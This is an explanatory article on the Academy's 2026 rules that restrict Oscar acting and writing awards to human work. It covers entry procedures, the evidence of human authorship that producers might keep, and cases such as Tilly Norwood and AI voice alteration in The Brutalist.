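# The Oscars' rules on AI-generated actors and screenplays

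## What the Academy decided and how Oscar eligibility works

On 1 May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, a body of more than 11,000 film professionals that awards the Oscars, restricted its acting and writing awards to human work. The restriction starts with the 99th Oscars on 14 March 2027, which cover films with a qualifying cinema release in 2026. Filmmakers may still use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from patterns learned from existing works, and films that rely on it can compete for most awards.

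The Academy listed twelve substantive rule changes in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), three of which concern AI. A role is eligible for an acting award only if it appears in the film's legal billing (its formal, contractually agreed credits) and is "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". A screenplay "must be human-authored" to be eligible for a writing award. Under the third change, the Academy may ask for "more information about the nature of the use and human authorship" if a film's use of generative AI raises questions.

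### Roles and scripts, not whole films

Oscar eligibility has two layers of rules, and the effect of each AI provision depends on which layer it belongs to. Rule Two sets the general conditions, which apply to a feature seeking any award. Under the Academy's rulebook for the 98th Oscars, a feature normally had to run longer than 40 minutes, reach cinemas before television or streaming, and complete a qualifying run of paid screenings on seven consecutive days at one cinema in one of six US metropolitan areas. Each award also has its own special rules, and a film or achievement that fails them is ineligible only for that award.

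*Only films with human actors, writers, will be eligible for Oscar nomination* (2026), a post on the blog disassociated, reproduces the new paragraphs. The acting and writing conditions are in the special rules for those categories, Rule Six for acting and Rule Twenty-four for writing. Only the Academy's right to ask questions is in Rule Two, and that paragraph does not limit how much AI a film may contain.

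A synthetic performer is a character made with generative AI that looks or sounds like an actor but is not a recognisable real person. If a film has a synthetic performer in the lead and a script written by a chatbot, the lead role cannot compete for an acting award and the script cannot compete for either writing award. Human actors in supporting roles can still win, as can the cinematographer, the composer and the editor, and neither provision keeps the film out of Best Picture. A synthetic performer in a minor role, such as a bartender in one scene, makes only that role ineligible.

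The new conditions cover four acting awards and two writing awards, out of the 24 awards the Academy gives in a normal year. The announcement set no AI condition for the other 18, but each of those has special rules that can also exclude a film. In November 2026, for example, the Academy ruled an AI-generated feature, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, ineligible for the animated feature award. The 98th rulebook also gave the Academy a general right to "deem any submission ineligible", with no appeal. But that power is older than the AI provisions, and the examples listed after it are filmed stage performances, re-edited versions of old films and television episodes.

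The Academy's acting rule is about "roles", but much of the coverage wrongly applied the new restrictions to whole films. Wellings (2026), in the British student newspaper article *Oscars say AI cannot win awards for acting and writing*, said that a film needs human writing and human performances to be eligible for any nomination. Binns and Thomas (2026) wrote that films featuring AI-generated actors "are now ineligible", although they then added that the rules do not ban AI. The headline at disassociated makes the same mistake, although the text below it quotes the rule correctly. Inverse suggested that the Academy could bar *As Deep as the Grave* from any Oscars campaign because it contains an AI recreation of the late actor Val Kilmer, but under the acting rule only the Kilmer role is in doubt.

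Headlines probably caused some of the confusion. The body of TheWrap's *Oscars Rule Changes Ban AI Actors and Overhaul International Submission Process* accurately states the limits for each category, but readers can easily take "ban AI actors" to mean a ban on films that contain them. Taipei Times (2026) correctly reported that the Academy was stressing human authorship "while not banning AI". The Next Web's *The Academy has not banned AI from the Oscars* is also correct on the main point, but it describes producers signing an "Affidavit of Human Origin", a document that appears in neither the Academy's announcement nor the three rule paragraphs.

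### Who makes the rules and who votes

Rule changes start in the Academy's branches, which are divisions by craft, such as actors, writers or animators. Each branch has an executive committee that decides questions of eligibility in its field and recommends changes. The international film award and the scientific and technical awards also have executive committees. The Awards Committee, which the producer Jennifer Fox chaired in 2025–26, formulates the rules from these recommendations, and the Board of Governors decides whether to approve them. The Academy's ordinary members do not vote on the rules. The board also elects the president and, according to the Academy, approves the budget and policy on governance and membership. It elected the producer Lynette Howell Taylor president in July 2025 (Academy, *Lynette Howell Taylor Elected Academy President*, 2025) and reelected her a year later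 (Schwartz, *Lynette Howell Taylor Reelected Academy President*, 2026).

The Academy first settles which entries are eligible and sends members lists of them. In most categories, members of the matching branch then choose the nominees, usually five, so actors nominate actors and writers nominate screenplays. The whole voting membership nominates for Best Picture. Some categories have an earlier round that produces a shortlist. For the international award, under the Academy's *Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award*, members who opt in rank up to fifteen films by secret ballot, the fifteen with the most votes advance, and a further ballot reduces them to five. In the final round, all active and life members may vote in every category, but since the 98th Oscars they must have watched all the nominees in a category to vote in it. *Film academy invites 529 new members* (Coyle,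 2026) put the number of voters at 10,338 if everyone invited in June 2026 accepted. The Academy had closer to 6,000 members a decade earlier.

A committee first decides whether an Oscar entry may go on the ballot. Thousands of members then judge how good it is, voting privately and without having to give reasons. Between 2025 and 2026, the Academy moved part of the judgement about AI use from the voters to the committees.

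### How AI entered the rulebook

AI became a labour issue in Hollywood before it became an awards issue. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike in May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA followed in July. Both disputes were also about pay, but Wellings is right to count the studios' use of AI to write scripts among the writers' main motives. Both strikes ended that autumn with new contracts. In the writers' contract, the studios agreed that AI output would not count as literary material and that they could not make a writer use AI. The actors' contract set terms on consent and payment for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's face, body or voice. When the Academy wrote "with their consent" into its acting rule three years later, it used an idea that studios and actors had already bargained over.

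AI became an issue at the Oscars during the awards season of early 2025, when Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, told a trade publication that the production had used voice-generating technology from Respeecher. The film won three Oscars from ten nominations, including best actor for Adrien Brody. Shezaz Hannan, in a Duke University series on AI in film, expects people to remember it for the controversy as well as the prizes. Binns and Thomas point to voice cloning in *Emilia Pérez*, and Deseret News (2025) reports that *Dune: Part Two* and *A Complete Unknown*, also nominated, had used AI tools. In all of these films, people gave the performances and software altered or assisted the work. Nobody had yet asked the Academy to honour a performance without a human performer.

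The Academy first responded on 21 April 2025, seven weeks after that ceremony. On the recommendation of its Science and Technology Council, it added a two-sentence paragraph on generative AI to Rule Two of *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025). Under the first sentence, generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". The second directs the Academy and each branch, when judging an achievement, to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

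The two sentences are a little awkward together. A voter who marks a film down because software designed most of its sets is following the authorship sentence, yet the use of AI has then harmed the film's chances. The most sensible way to reconcile them is for voters to ignore the mere presence of a tool and consider how the creative work was divided between people and software. How much weight to give that division was up to each voter. The paragraph set no threshold, did not require anyone to tell voters how AI had been used, and attached no penalty to any kind of use. It was guidance that members had to apply to whatever they happened to know about a film. In the case of *The Brutalist*, they knew about the AI use because an editor had given an interview.

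Generative video improved quickly. During the strikes, it had mostly meant short, unstable clips. By 2026, the company Particle6 was promoting a synthetic performer, Tilly Norwood, as an actress, and fully generated features were on the way. Established directors were also using the technology. In May 2026, two weeks after the Academy's announcement, the Cannes festival showed *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, a documentary for which Steven Soderbergh had made surreal images with AI programs from Meta, the festival's new commercial partner. Newsday reported that most critics there scorned the choice. Under the Academy's rules, such images don't affect a documentary's eligibility because they are neither a role nor a screenplay, though voters can judge them as they choose.

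The 2026 text keeps both sentences of the 2025 paragraph word for word. It adds a third, on the Academy's right to request information, and puts the conditions on acting and writing into the special rules for those awards. Rule Two did not bar a synthetic performance from the ballot for the 98th Oscars, so the Academy's actors would have judged it themselves. For the 99th, such a performance is ineligible. Human involvement is now a condition of entry in the six acting and writing categories. In the other categories, voters still consider the degree of human involvement, and the only change is that the Academy can now request information about it.

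TheWrap called the new language the Academy's "strongest-yet dismissal of AI contributions". That description is fair for performances and scripts but too strong for visual effects, sound, editing and the other categories, because the rule that AI tools neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination is still in force.

The Academy treated its conditions for screenplays and acting somewhat differently. Its announcement said the rules now "codify" human authorship of screenplays, which suggests it thought it was writing down what everyone already assumed, but it presented the acting condition as a plain change. An acting role has to be "demonstrably" human, which points to some kind of proof, and the performer has to have agreed. The writing condition has no similar word and does not settle how much help from a chatbot a human author may accept. Rule Twenty-four requires an explicit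 screenwriting credit in the legal billing, but a credit is evidence of who has the contractual claim to a script, and only indirectly of who or what wrote it.

### The Academy's reasons

The Academy has described these changes as routine. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* reported a statement from the day after the announcement, in which the Academy said that its eligibility standards had always evolved alongside technologies such as sound, colour and CGI (computer-generated imagery), that AI was no different, and that it reviews the rules every year.

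The comparison fits the 2025 paragraph well, since sound, colour and CGI all began as novelties that some filmmakers distrusted and became tools that nobody now holds against a film. It fits the conditions of 2026 less well. The Academy tended to respond to earlier technologies by adding awards. It introduced one for sound recording in 1930, and for the films of 1939 it split the cinematography award in two so that colour had its own. For AI, it has created no new award and has barred one use of the technology from six existing ones. The likely reason is that a synthetic performer replaces the person whose work the award is meant to honour, which a microphone or a colour negative never did. This is a decent argument for the rule, but it depends on AI being different from those earlier technologies.

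Howell Taylor came closer to that argument. "Humans have to be at the center of the creative process," she said in early May, in comments that Taipei Times carried. She expected the Academy's conversations about AI to change with the technology, but not its commitment to human authorship in deciding eligibility. Bill Kramer, the Academy's chief executive, was more guarded. According to PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026), he told the Associated Press that the Academy, like everyone in the industry, "will be assessing this every year". Their statements describe a fixed principle with adjustable rules, so entrants would be unwise to assume that the wording for the 99th Oscars will still apply to the 100th.

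Kramer has also hinted at why the limits differ so much from one award to another. According to the agency Winsome Marketing, he told *The Guardian* that on AI, "our visual effects branch feels very differently than our writers' branch." Since rule changes begin as recommendations from the branches' executive committees, one would expect strict conditions where a craft feels threatened by AI and loose ones where it has worked with similar software for decades. The 2026 rules fit that pattern. This does not prove how the Academy reached them, as the committees' recommendations are not public, but it is a simpler explanation than any theory of art that treats a screenplay differently from a digital landscape.

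Howell Taylor discussed AI again in an interview with the trade paper *Variety* at the Tokyo International Film Festival in October 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised her remarks in *奥斯卡定调* (2026). According to the summary, she said that AI had long been part of visual effects and post-production, and that the Academy would keep discussing what it meant for eligibility. She also said that technical progress could improve the audience's experience, but the core of a film had to be a human-driven process. Her remarks have been translated, so that wording may not be exact. The site itself concluded that a film in which AI replaces the central human contribution may struggle to win recognition. This is a plausible forecast of how members will vote, but it describes the rules accurately only for acting and writing.

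She also named copyright, transparency and disclosure as practical problems for the Academy in making rules on AI. Copyright is a surprising inclusion because none of the three provisions addresses it, though much of the anger at generative AI in Hollywood is about companies training their models on films and scripts without permission. The Academy has no stated ground for objecting if a visual effects team uses a model trained on such material. It has made a start on transparency and disclosure by giving itself the right to ask questions once doubts have arisen about a particular film.

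## Entering a film and answering the Academy's questions about AI

A producer or distributor has to enter a film for the Oscars, and most of the paperwork is about cinemas, dates and credits. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences (2025) set out the steps in its rulebook for the 98th Oscars. It has since published new dates for the 99th but listed no substantive changes to the steps for an ordinary feature, so the 98th rulebook is still a good guide.

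### From the cinema to the ballot

A film first needs a qualifying run in one of six US areas: Los Angeles County, New York City, the San Francisco Bay Area, Chicago, Dallas-Fort Worth or Atlanta. Under the rules for the 98th Academy Awards, the cinema must show the film at least three times a day, with one screening starting between 6 p.m. and 10 p.m., and the distributor must advertise it in the normal way. Earlier festival screenings don't disqualify it, and up to 15% of its running time may appear on television or streaming beforehand.

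The entrant then completes the Oscars Submission Form online. There is no fee. According to the Academy's *FAQ* for entrants, the form supplies verified credits, distribution details and technical data, which the Academy also uses for its nominations announcements and credits database. The entrant must name the cinema, give the dates and times of the run, and upload the full legal billing, from opening titles to end credits. Everyone with a "producer" or "produced by" credit must sign the form.

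The form may also limit which performances the Academy has to check. Under the Academy's instructions for the 92nd Oscars, a producer could list up to ten actors and ten actresses, including voice actors in animated films, and only those listed could compete for acting awards. If that is still the practice, a producer can leave a synthetic performer off the form, and the Academy then has no acting entry to rule on for that role.

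Most categories have two deadlines, and the date of the qualifying run determines which one applies. The Academy's *Awards Submissions* page listed these dates for the 99th Oscars, all at 5 p.m. Los Angeles time:

| Award | Qualifying run | Entry due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General entry, Best Picture, animated feature | January to June 2026 | 17 September |
| | July to December 2026 | 12 November |
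| Documentary feature | October 2025 to June 2026 | 13 August |
| | July to December 2026 | 15 October |
| Animated, documentary and live action shorts | October 2025 to June 2026 | 13 August |
| | July to September 2026 | 8 October |
| International feature | October 2025 to September 2026 | 22 October |
| Original song | January to December 2026 | 14 October |
| Original score | January to December 2026 | 4 November |

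The later international date is probably an extension. Both the May announcement and the Academy's *Rule Sixteen Special Rules for the International Feature Film Award* gave 30 September, and the Academy reserves the right to change any date. An entrant who saw both dates would have been wise to work to the earlier one.

Clerical errors can disqualify an entry before anyone judges its merits. Film Music Reporter, citing *Variety*, said Nathan Johnson's score for *Knives Out* was disqualified because of an "administrative mixup".

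### A film that opens in December

Suppose a drama opens at one cinema in Los Angeles County on Friday 18 December 2026. Its seven-day qualifying run ends on Thursday 24 December, but its entry is due on 12 November, five weeks before the first paid screening. The Academy used the same arrangement a year earlier. According to *Oscars Submission Forms Due November 13 for 98th Oscars* (2025), the form was due in November and the film had until 31 December to open. Under the 98th rules, the entrant also had to send documentation from the cinema by the deadline, confirming that the film would meet the release requirements.

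That year's deadline for withdrawing a film was 1 December. Under the rules, withdrawing a film or failing to complete its run could lead to disqualification from future awards.

To compete for Best Picture at the 98th Oscars, a film's producer also had to file a confidential form on representation and inclusion, meet two of its four standards, and show the film for seven days in ten of the top 50 US markets within 45 days of release. Forty-five days from 18 December is 1 February, but the Academy also set a final date of 22 January, the day of the nominations. A similar cut-off in 2027 would leave this film about five weeks to expand to those markets.

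The Academy reviews entries and publishes lists of eligible films, but a place on a list can be provisional. When the Academy named a record 38 eligible animated features on 23 November 2026, some still needed a qualifying release, according to Inquisitr's *Academy lists Toy Story 5 among record 38 animated Oscar contenders* (2026). The Academy's *317 Feature Films in Contention for 98th Academy Awards* carried a similar warning about late releases that failed to complete their wider run for Best Picture.

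Preliminary voting for the 99th Oscars runs from 7 to 11 December, and the Academy announces the shortlists on 15 December. If the composer of this drama entered the score by 4 November, music branch members could vote on it a week before the public could buy a ticket. Final presentations for casting, makeup and hairstyling, sound and visual effects are on 8–10 January, and the ceremony is on 14 March.

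Because of the early deadline, the crew of a December release may still be working on its effects and dialogue in November, when the form is due. If an editor uses software to rebuild an actor's line after the producers have signed, the producers have vouched for a slightly different film. Under the 98th rules, the Academy judges eligibility by the credits on the version in the qualifying run, or as the production company certifies them. A later change to that version puts the achievement at risk. A careful producer would therefore check the film's AI use before signing and again when the film is finished.

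### What the Academy may ask

The Academy may request information "if questions arise", but neither its announcement nor the three AI provisions require a producer to disclose AI use before then. During the previous awards season, The Ankler's *The Oscars' AI Lie* complained that nobody had compelled the producers of *One Battle After Another* and *Sinners*, the frontrunners for Best Picture, to disclose how they had used AI, and little has changed for films that attract no suspicion.

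The wording doesn't limit what can prompt a question. It could be a committee member's own doubt, a complaint from a crew member or an interview like the one that drew attention to *The Brutalist*. A producer who talks openly about AI is therefore more likely to be questioned than one who keeps quiet, even if the quiet one used more of it. The Academy could hardly investigate every film, since 317 features were eligible the previous year, but a short compulsory question on the entry form would have treated entrants more equally.

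The Academy also has no stated deadline for asking about AI. The eligibility review is the obvious time to ask, but the Academy has removed entries later than that. Screen Daily's *Better Man* article reproduces a letter from the 97th Oscars in which the music branch's executive committee took a song off the shortlist after reviewing materials, citing the rule that words and music must be original and written specifically for the film. A shortlisted screenplay may be equally at risk of removal if evidence about its authorship emerges in January.

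The Academy has published no threshold for acceptable AI use, no list of evidence that would satisfy it and no deadline for replying. Howell Taylor confirmed that the Academy would review roles "on a case-by-case basis", according to Videomaker's *Academy confirms only humans can win Oscars for acting and writing*. This approach is defensible in the first year of a rule about a fast-changing technology, since a detailed test might be out of date by the ceremony. But it makes preparation harder for entrants, who must decide during filming which records to keep for a question they may receive a year later.

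The rules also state no penalty specific to AI, either for using too much of it or for giving a false answer about it. The Academy has written such provisions on other subjects. Under Rule Sixteen, an international film can lose its eligibility if the selection committee fails to disclose accurate information about the crew's citizenship, credits or business affiliations, though one paragraph makes this automatic and another makes it discretionary. United Arab Emirates University goes further on AI in one of its arts awards. Applicants must disclose AI use at every stage, and judges may disqualify work that relies substantially on AI output without a clear creative contribution from the applicant.

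The Academy could instead use its general powers. It can deem any submission ineligible, and the 98th rules let it respond to a credit dispute by rejecting every claim, listing the credits as "in controversy" or withholding an award until the parties settle. If a credited screenwriter's collaborator alleged that a chatbot had produced the script, the Academy could plausibly treat the matter as a credit dispute.

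An unsatisfactory answer could make a role or a screenplay ineligible. In the other categories, the Academy might share what it learns with voters, but it has not said whether they will see a producer's answers.

### The reported "Affidavit of Human Origin"

The Next Web described an affidavit that would enforce the new rules by having producers certify "under penalty of disqualification" that humans gave the credited performances and wrote the credited screenplays. The announcement, the AI provisions and the Academy's FAQ for entrants do not mention the affidavit, so the claim is unconfirmed and not a sound basis for planning an entry.

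The Next Web may have misdescribed the ordinary entry form, which producers do sign. An affidavit would make each producer vouch in advance for the human origin of the work, whereas the signatures on the form are meant, under the 98th rules, to ensure that everyone knows the criteria, the deadlines and the designated award recipients. A producer who deliberately credited a synthetic performance to a human actor would still break the rules, because the entry must include "full, complete and authentic screen credits".

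Even if the affidavit existed, it would only add a promise. The Next Web concedes that it would depend on producers' honesty and the Academy's limited ability to investigate.

### Records that could answer a question

The Academy has not said what evidence it wants, so a production has to work out what would persuade a sceptical committee. A screenwriter could usefully keep the same records that students are told to save under a course policy at Villanova University: drafts, notes, version histories and complete transcripts of AI assistance. The policy makes students responsible for proving their authorship if questions arise.

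Dated drafts show how a script changed, with scenes added, moved and cut in response to notes from a director or producer. They are more convincing when someone else holds copies, such as email attachments or an online version history, because writers can easily change the dates on their own files. Their main weakness is that a draft containing dialogue retyped from a chatbot looks like any other. Drafts are still better evidence than an AI-text detector's result, since they at least record how the work developed.

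Unedited footage from the set is the best starting point for verifying a performance. A continuous take, with the sound recording and the day's call sheet (the schedule of who had to be on set), shows that a particular person played the scene. An effects team might have replaced the face afterwards, or a sound editor the voice, so a committee would need to compare the take with the finished shot. A single clip will become easier to fake as generative video improves. Matching takes from several cameras would be harder to fabricate, especially if crew members could vouch for them.

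Performance capture data records an actor's movements and expressions as measurements. It can show that human movement drove a digital character, and comparing it with the final animation can show how much the animators changed. The data does not identify the performer, so the production should also keep the video of the actor at work.

Contracts show whom a production hired and what those people agreed to, so they are central to the question of consent. But they are weak evidence of who did the work, because a studio can sign and pay an actor and then generate half the scenes with AI.

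Logs of AI tools are the most direct evidence of what the software contributed. A useful log would include the prompts, outputs, dates and tool name, and would note what the production kept. Guidance from the Georgia Technology Authority tells employees of that US state to record queries and responses outside the AI software so that others can audit them later. Film productions have another reason to keep records outside the software, because the company behind a film often winds down after release and its software accounts may close with it. A log that showed a writer asking for historical research, and never for dialogue, would be valuable evidence, but it could be incomplete because the writer could have used a personal account for the dialogue.

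Relying on logs also gives productions an incentive to keep fewer of them. A production that records everything gives the Academy more to object to than one that records nothing, and the Academy has not said how it would treat missing records.

The Next Web suggests that provenance data, machine-readable information embedded in a file about how someone made it, could eventually make producers' declarations verifiable. It notes that ByteDance has added watermarks to its video generator, Seedance 2.0. Such a mark could expose a clip that a producer had passed off as camera footage. A missing mark is much weaker evidence, because not every generator adds one and later processing can remove it. Even if the committee found a mark, it would still have to ask what the clip contributed to the role, because the Academy allows AI in most of a film.

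No single record is conclusive, so the strongest case would come from consistent records that different people made at the time. In the December drama, a contract, a call sheet, a raw take and the finished shot could together settle most doubts about a supporting actor. These would be easy to keep during production but might be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

### Who decides, and whether anyone can challenge the decision

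The Academy has not published a separate procedure for AI questions, but its existing procedures suggest how it might handle them. According to the Academy's *International Feature Film FAQs*, administrators check the documents for international features, and then the executive committee meets to resolve eligibility questions. Similarly, the awards office passes music materials to the music branch's committee. Doubts about a role or a script would presumably go to the actors' or writers' committee. The 98th rules also let the Awards Committee step in to keep decisions consistent across categories, which could be useful if two branches disagreed about the same software.

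The 98th rules state that "No appeals are permitted" after a ruling. In practice, committees have reviewed rulings, and filmmakers have appealed over *Apollo 10½* and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. An entrant can also argue before the ruling. AwardsWatch's *Oscars* reported that lawyers were involved before the Academy deemed the scores of *Hamnet*, *Wicked: For Good* and *The Testament of Ann Lee* eligible for the 98th awards. Big distributors can afford lawyers more easily than small ones. Because no entrant has a right to a second hearing, it is safer to give the committee the whole case, with the records, the first time.

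A recent dispute over music, which was not about AI, shows that a good case may not persuade the Academy. The director Tony Gilroy hired nine composers for *Behemoth!*, a film about a cellist, and entered their score as the work of a collective. The Academy ruled the score ineligible in late November 2026. The A.V. Club's *Tony Gilroy's Behemoth! not allowed to compete for Best Original Score* quotes Gilroy calling the ruling "a frightened decision". He pointed out that the film had nine humans on its cue sheet (the list of its music and composers) and 300 human musicians.

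According to Inquisitr's *Tony Gilroy calls Academy ruling on his 9-composer score 'a frightened decision'* (2026), Gilroy applied in September with the Academy's encouragement. His letter, which all nine composers endorsed, described their equal pay, equal billing and unanimous approval of important decisions. The Academy answered about two months later, just before Thanksgiving and less than two weeks before preliminary voting.

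An Academy representative did not say which provision the score had failed to meet and noted that all decisions are final. The likely provision is in Rule Nineteen, which bars scores "assembled from the music of more than one composer". IndieWire and Gold Derby reported that the committee had made exactly that finding. If so, the ruling looks like a fairly ordinary application of an existing rule. But the film's director had to learn the probable reason from the trade press, whereas the Academy cited a rule and section number in its *Better Man* letter.

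An entrant in a dispute over AI would be in a weaker position than Gilroy, who had a detailed rule to argue against, with stated exceptions for two or three equal collaborators and for a "recognized band". A screenwriter accused of relying on a chatbot has only the phrase "human-authored". If the committee gave no reasons for its decision, neither that writer nor later entrants would learn how much AI help is too much.

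Gilroy also objected to who had made the decision. The Academy does not disclose the members of its music committee, and he asked why the voters could not decide instead. He accepted that the Academy needs standards, and some of his complaint is a director's disappointment at losing. But his objection is stronger when applied to AI, because only a year earlier the Academy had left judgements about AI to the voters.

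## Deciding whether a human performed the role

Most roles will give the Academy's committee no reason to doubt that a human performed them, because the actor is on screen and a crew watched the filming. The decision is difficult when software made or changed part of what the audience sees or hears.

### The tests in the acting rule

Under the 2026 rule, a role is eligible only if it appears in the film's legal billing and humans demonstrably performed it. The performers must also have consented, which is a separate problem when the actor has died, as with Val Kilmer.

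The billing test adds little to the earlier rule. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences already excluded uncredited performances under Rule Six for the 98th Oscars. The new wording ties the credit to the formal billing, which the entrant has to upload anyway. But billing only shows who the production claims played the role, and a producer could bill a synthetic performer as an actor.

The old Rule Six referred to actors and actresses without requiring them to be human, presumably because nobody had thought it necessary. Its closest requirement was a clause that made a performance ineligible if another actor had dubbed all of the performer's dialogue. Dubbed singing did not disqualify a performance unless the singing was the entire performance. Dubbing is not on the Academy's list of substantive changes for the 99th Oscars, so the clause probably still applies.

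The new condition requires only that a human gave the performance, while the dubbing clause requires that the person who receives the award gave enough of it. If one person speaks every line on set and another replaces every line in a studio, humans have performed the whole role, but the dubbing clause still makes the actor on screen ineligible.

The word "demonstrably" in the acting rule puts the burden of proof on the entrant. Mediaweek's *Hollywood shuts the door on AI at the Oscars* credited the Academy with explicitly defining human authorship for the first time, but the acting rule doesn't define "performed" or "demonstrably". It also doesn't set a standard of proof, so the actors' committee will presumably have to choose one. "Demonstrably" probably matters most when the committee cannot tell whether a human gave the performance, because it then has grounds to refuse the entry.

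### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood looks like the easiest case. Particle6, a London production company, introduced the AI-generated character in a light-hearted video in July 2025. Its founder, Eline van der Velden, said the company was talking to agencies about signing "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", according to Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?* (2025). Hollywood took little notice until late September, when Particle6 announced an AI talent studio, Xicoia, at the Zurich Film Festival. By then, Tilly had appeared only in social media clips, delivering monologues to the camera.

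The reaction was mostly hostile. The actors' union said that Tilly "is not an actor" but a character generated by a computer program trained on the work of professional performers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. Its president, Sean Astin, pointed out that studios must give notice and bargain before they use a synthetic performer. The Oscar winner Ariana DeBose objected that the technology "mines from the work of human creatives without consent or pay". Emily Blunt called the idea of agents representing Tilly "terrifying", according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood Drops Dreadful Music Video* (2026). Whoopi Goldberg was calmer, saying "Bring it on" because human faces and bodies still moved differently, though she thought the difference might disappear in two or three years.

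Van der Velden replied that Tilly was a "piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being. Fortune (2025) reported that she also wanted AI characters to be "judged as part of their own genre" and not compared directly with human actors. In FEED's *IBC Issue 2026 Newsletter* (2026), she described her work with Tilly as closer to animation. If she is right, the Academy has only excluded Tilly from a category, Best Actress, where the character didn't belong anyway. Particle6's publicity has been less consistent. NPR noted that a post on Tilly's Instagram account in March 2026 read "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!"

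The clips from 2025 would fail the human-performance test. People wrote the material, instructed the software and selected the results, but choosing between generated takes is closer to directing or editing than to acting.

Particle6's next production, the four-minute music video "Take the Lead", was less clear-cut. It came out in March 2026, just before the 98th Oscars. The company's announcement, *AI Superstar Tilly Norwood Drops Debut Musical Comedy Video* (2026), says that the song was generated with Suno, an AI music program, but that van der Velden acted out Tilly's part using performance capture. Creativepool's *Particle6 London* describes the result as van der Velden's performance with "AI post-production layered on top", and lists an actor among the 18 people who made the video. A human therefore provided Tilly's movements and expressions, but Suno apparently generated her singing.

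*A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a bulletin from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA on its film and television contract, explains that a digital character with a live performer's voice is not a "synthetic performer". If van der Velden voiced Tilly in a film, the character would fall outside that definition, even if software generated every image. The Academy has no such rule based on voice and would have to consider the whole role.

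The Academy may have to make this decision for *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama that would be Tilly's first leading role in a feature. *Particle6 announces feature starring AI character* (Considine, 2026) reported that the film followed months of AI test scenes and would combine a traditional crew with AI specialists. It was still in early development in July 2026, so it is very unlikely to be ready for the 99th Oscars. In that case, Tilly, the best-known target of the acting rule, would have no role for the Academy to exclude this year.

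If van der Velden acted all of Tilly's scenes in *Misaligned* with performance capture, spoke the lines herself and appeared in the legal billing as the actor in the role, she would have a respectable case for eligibility. Any nomination would go to her, not Tilly. Her case would be weaker if she acted only some of the scenes, or if the software added expressions she never made. Particle6 seems to understand the value of proof, since it offered journalists video of the capture sessions for "Take the Lead".

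### Accents and singing

The University of Melbourne's *When does an actor stop, and AI begin?*, published shortly before the 2025 Oscars, discusses whether actors should be eligible for awards if AI has refined their performances. It focuses on *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez*, which both used software from the Ukrainian company Respeecher to alter actors' voices.

In *The Brutalist*, Adrien Brody plays a Hungarian-Jewish architect and speaks some of his lines in Hungarian. He and his co-star, Felicity Jones, spent months working on their accents with a dialect coach. Dávid Jancsó, the film's editor and a native speaker, wanted pronunciation that no Hungarian could fault. According to Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry about Adrien Brody's AI-assisted Oscar* (2025), the production first tried replacing some of the Hungarian with other actors' voices, then fed recordings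 of Jancsó's voice into Respeecher's software.

Respeecher's *Adrien Brody & The Brutalist* (2025) explains how software corrected Brody's pronunciation. Brody's recording provided the emotion, rhythm and timing of each line, and a recording by Jancsó, a native speaker, provided the correct sounds. The software mapped those sounds onto Brody's speech, changing faulty vowels and consonants and leaving the rest of the line as he had spoken it. The audience hears Brody's voice throughout, but a few sounds follow Jancsó's pronunciation.

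Accounts of how much the software changed are hard to reconcile. TheWrap's *‘The Brutalist’ Editor Admits Film Used AI to Make a Key Part* reported that the filmmakers used AI to fill "minor language gaps" in a key part of the film. Jancsó had said the work affected most of the actors' Hungarian dialogue. The director, Brady Corbet, told TheWrap that the sound team had refined only "certain vowels and letters" and changed no English. Even by Jancsó's account, the software left most of Brody's performance untouched, because most of it is in English.

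Brody's role would almost certainly be eligible now. He is credited in the billing, he played the part on set, and the original sound recordings could show what he said there. The dubbing clause wouldn't exclude him, since it applies only when another actor replaces all of the dialogue. Respeecher says a film is eligible if its makers are "upfront about using the tech", but the Academy has never made that a condition. A voter may still feel that an accent is part of what an acting award honours and mark Brody down for the help, but that wouldn't affect his eligibility.

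The changes to *Emilia Pérez* were probably more extensive. Karla Sofía Gascón, a Best Actress nominee for the title role, had to sing notes outside her range. Culture Elixir (2025), a small website, reported an interview with Cyril Holtz, the film's re-recording mixer. He said the production had extended her register by using Respeecher to blend her singing with that of Camille, the French pop star who co-wrote the score. This kind of software can make a note sung by one person sound like another person's voice, whereas ordinary pitch correction only moves a note the singer has already produced.

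Respeecher describes its work more modestly, as improving pitch and pronunciation, but it has a commercial interest in downplaying how much its product changes a performance. The song credits in Netflix Tudum's *Emilia Pérez Music* fit Holtz's account better because they list Camille beside Gascón on "El Mal", "El Amor" and "Perdóname", although Camille may also have sung separate parts on those songs.

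Gascón certainly did a lot of the work. The Awards Focus interview *A song would change the script* describes two years of coaching, after which she sang on set with Camille's voice in her ear. According to the magazine Definition, the finished songs mix pre-recorded tracks, live singing and voices recorded after the shoot. None of these accounts gives how much of any song is Gascón's own, and the layering might make that hard to work out even from the production's files.

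The committee wouldn't need to know this about an actor in Gascón's position. She has many spoken scenes, so the singing is only part of her performance, and under the dubbing clause she would have stayed eligible even if Camille had sung every note. The outcome is less clear if Suno had generated all the singing. The Academy wrote the clause with human singers in mind, and if a machine had produced half an hour of a musical's songs, a committee might reasonably find that humans had not performed the leading role.

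### Performance capture, de-aging, face replacement and AI dubbing

These techniques can leave very little of the actor's own face, body or voice in the finished film. The actor's contribution varies by technique, so the record that would show it varies too.

| Technique | What the actor supplies | What the software supplies | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance capture | Movement, expressions and usually the voice | The character's appearance, and corrections to its movement | Video of the actor beside the captured data and final animation |
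| De-aging | A complete performance | A younger face or voice | The same take before and after the alteration |
| Face replacement | A face, while a double often supplies the body | The join between the two people | Separate footage of the actor and the double |
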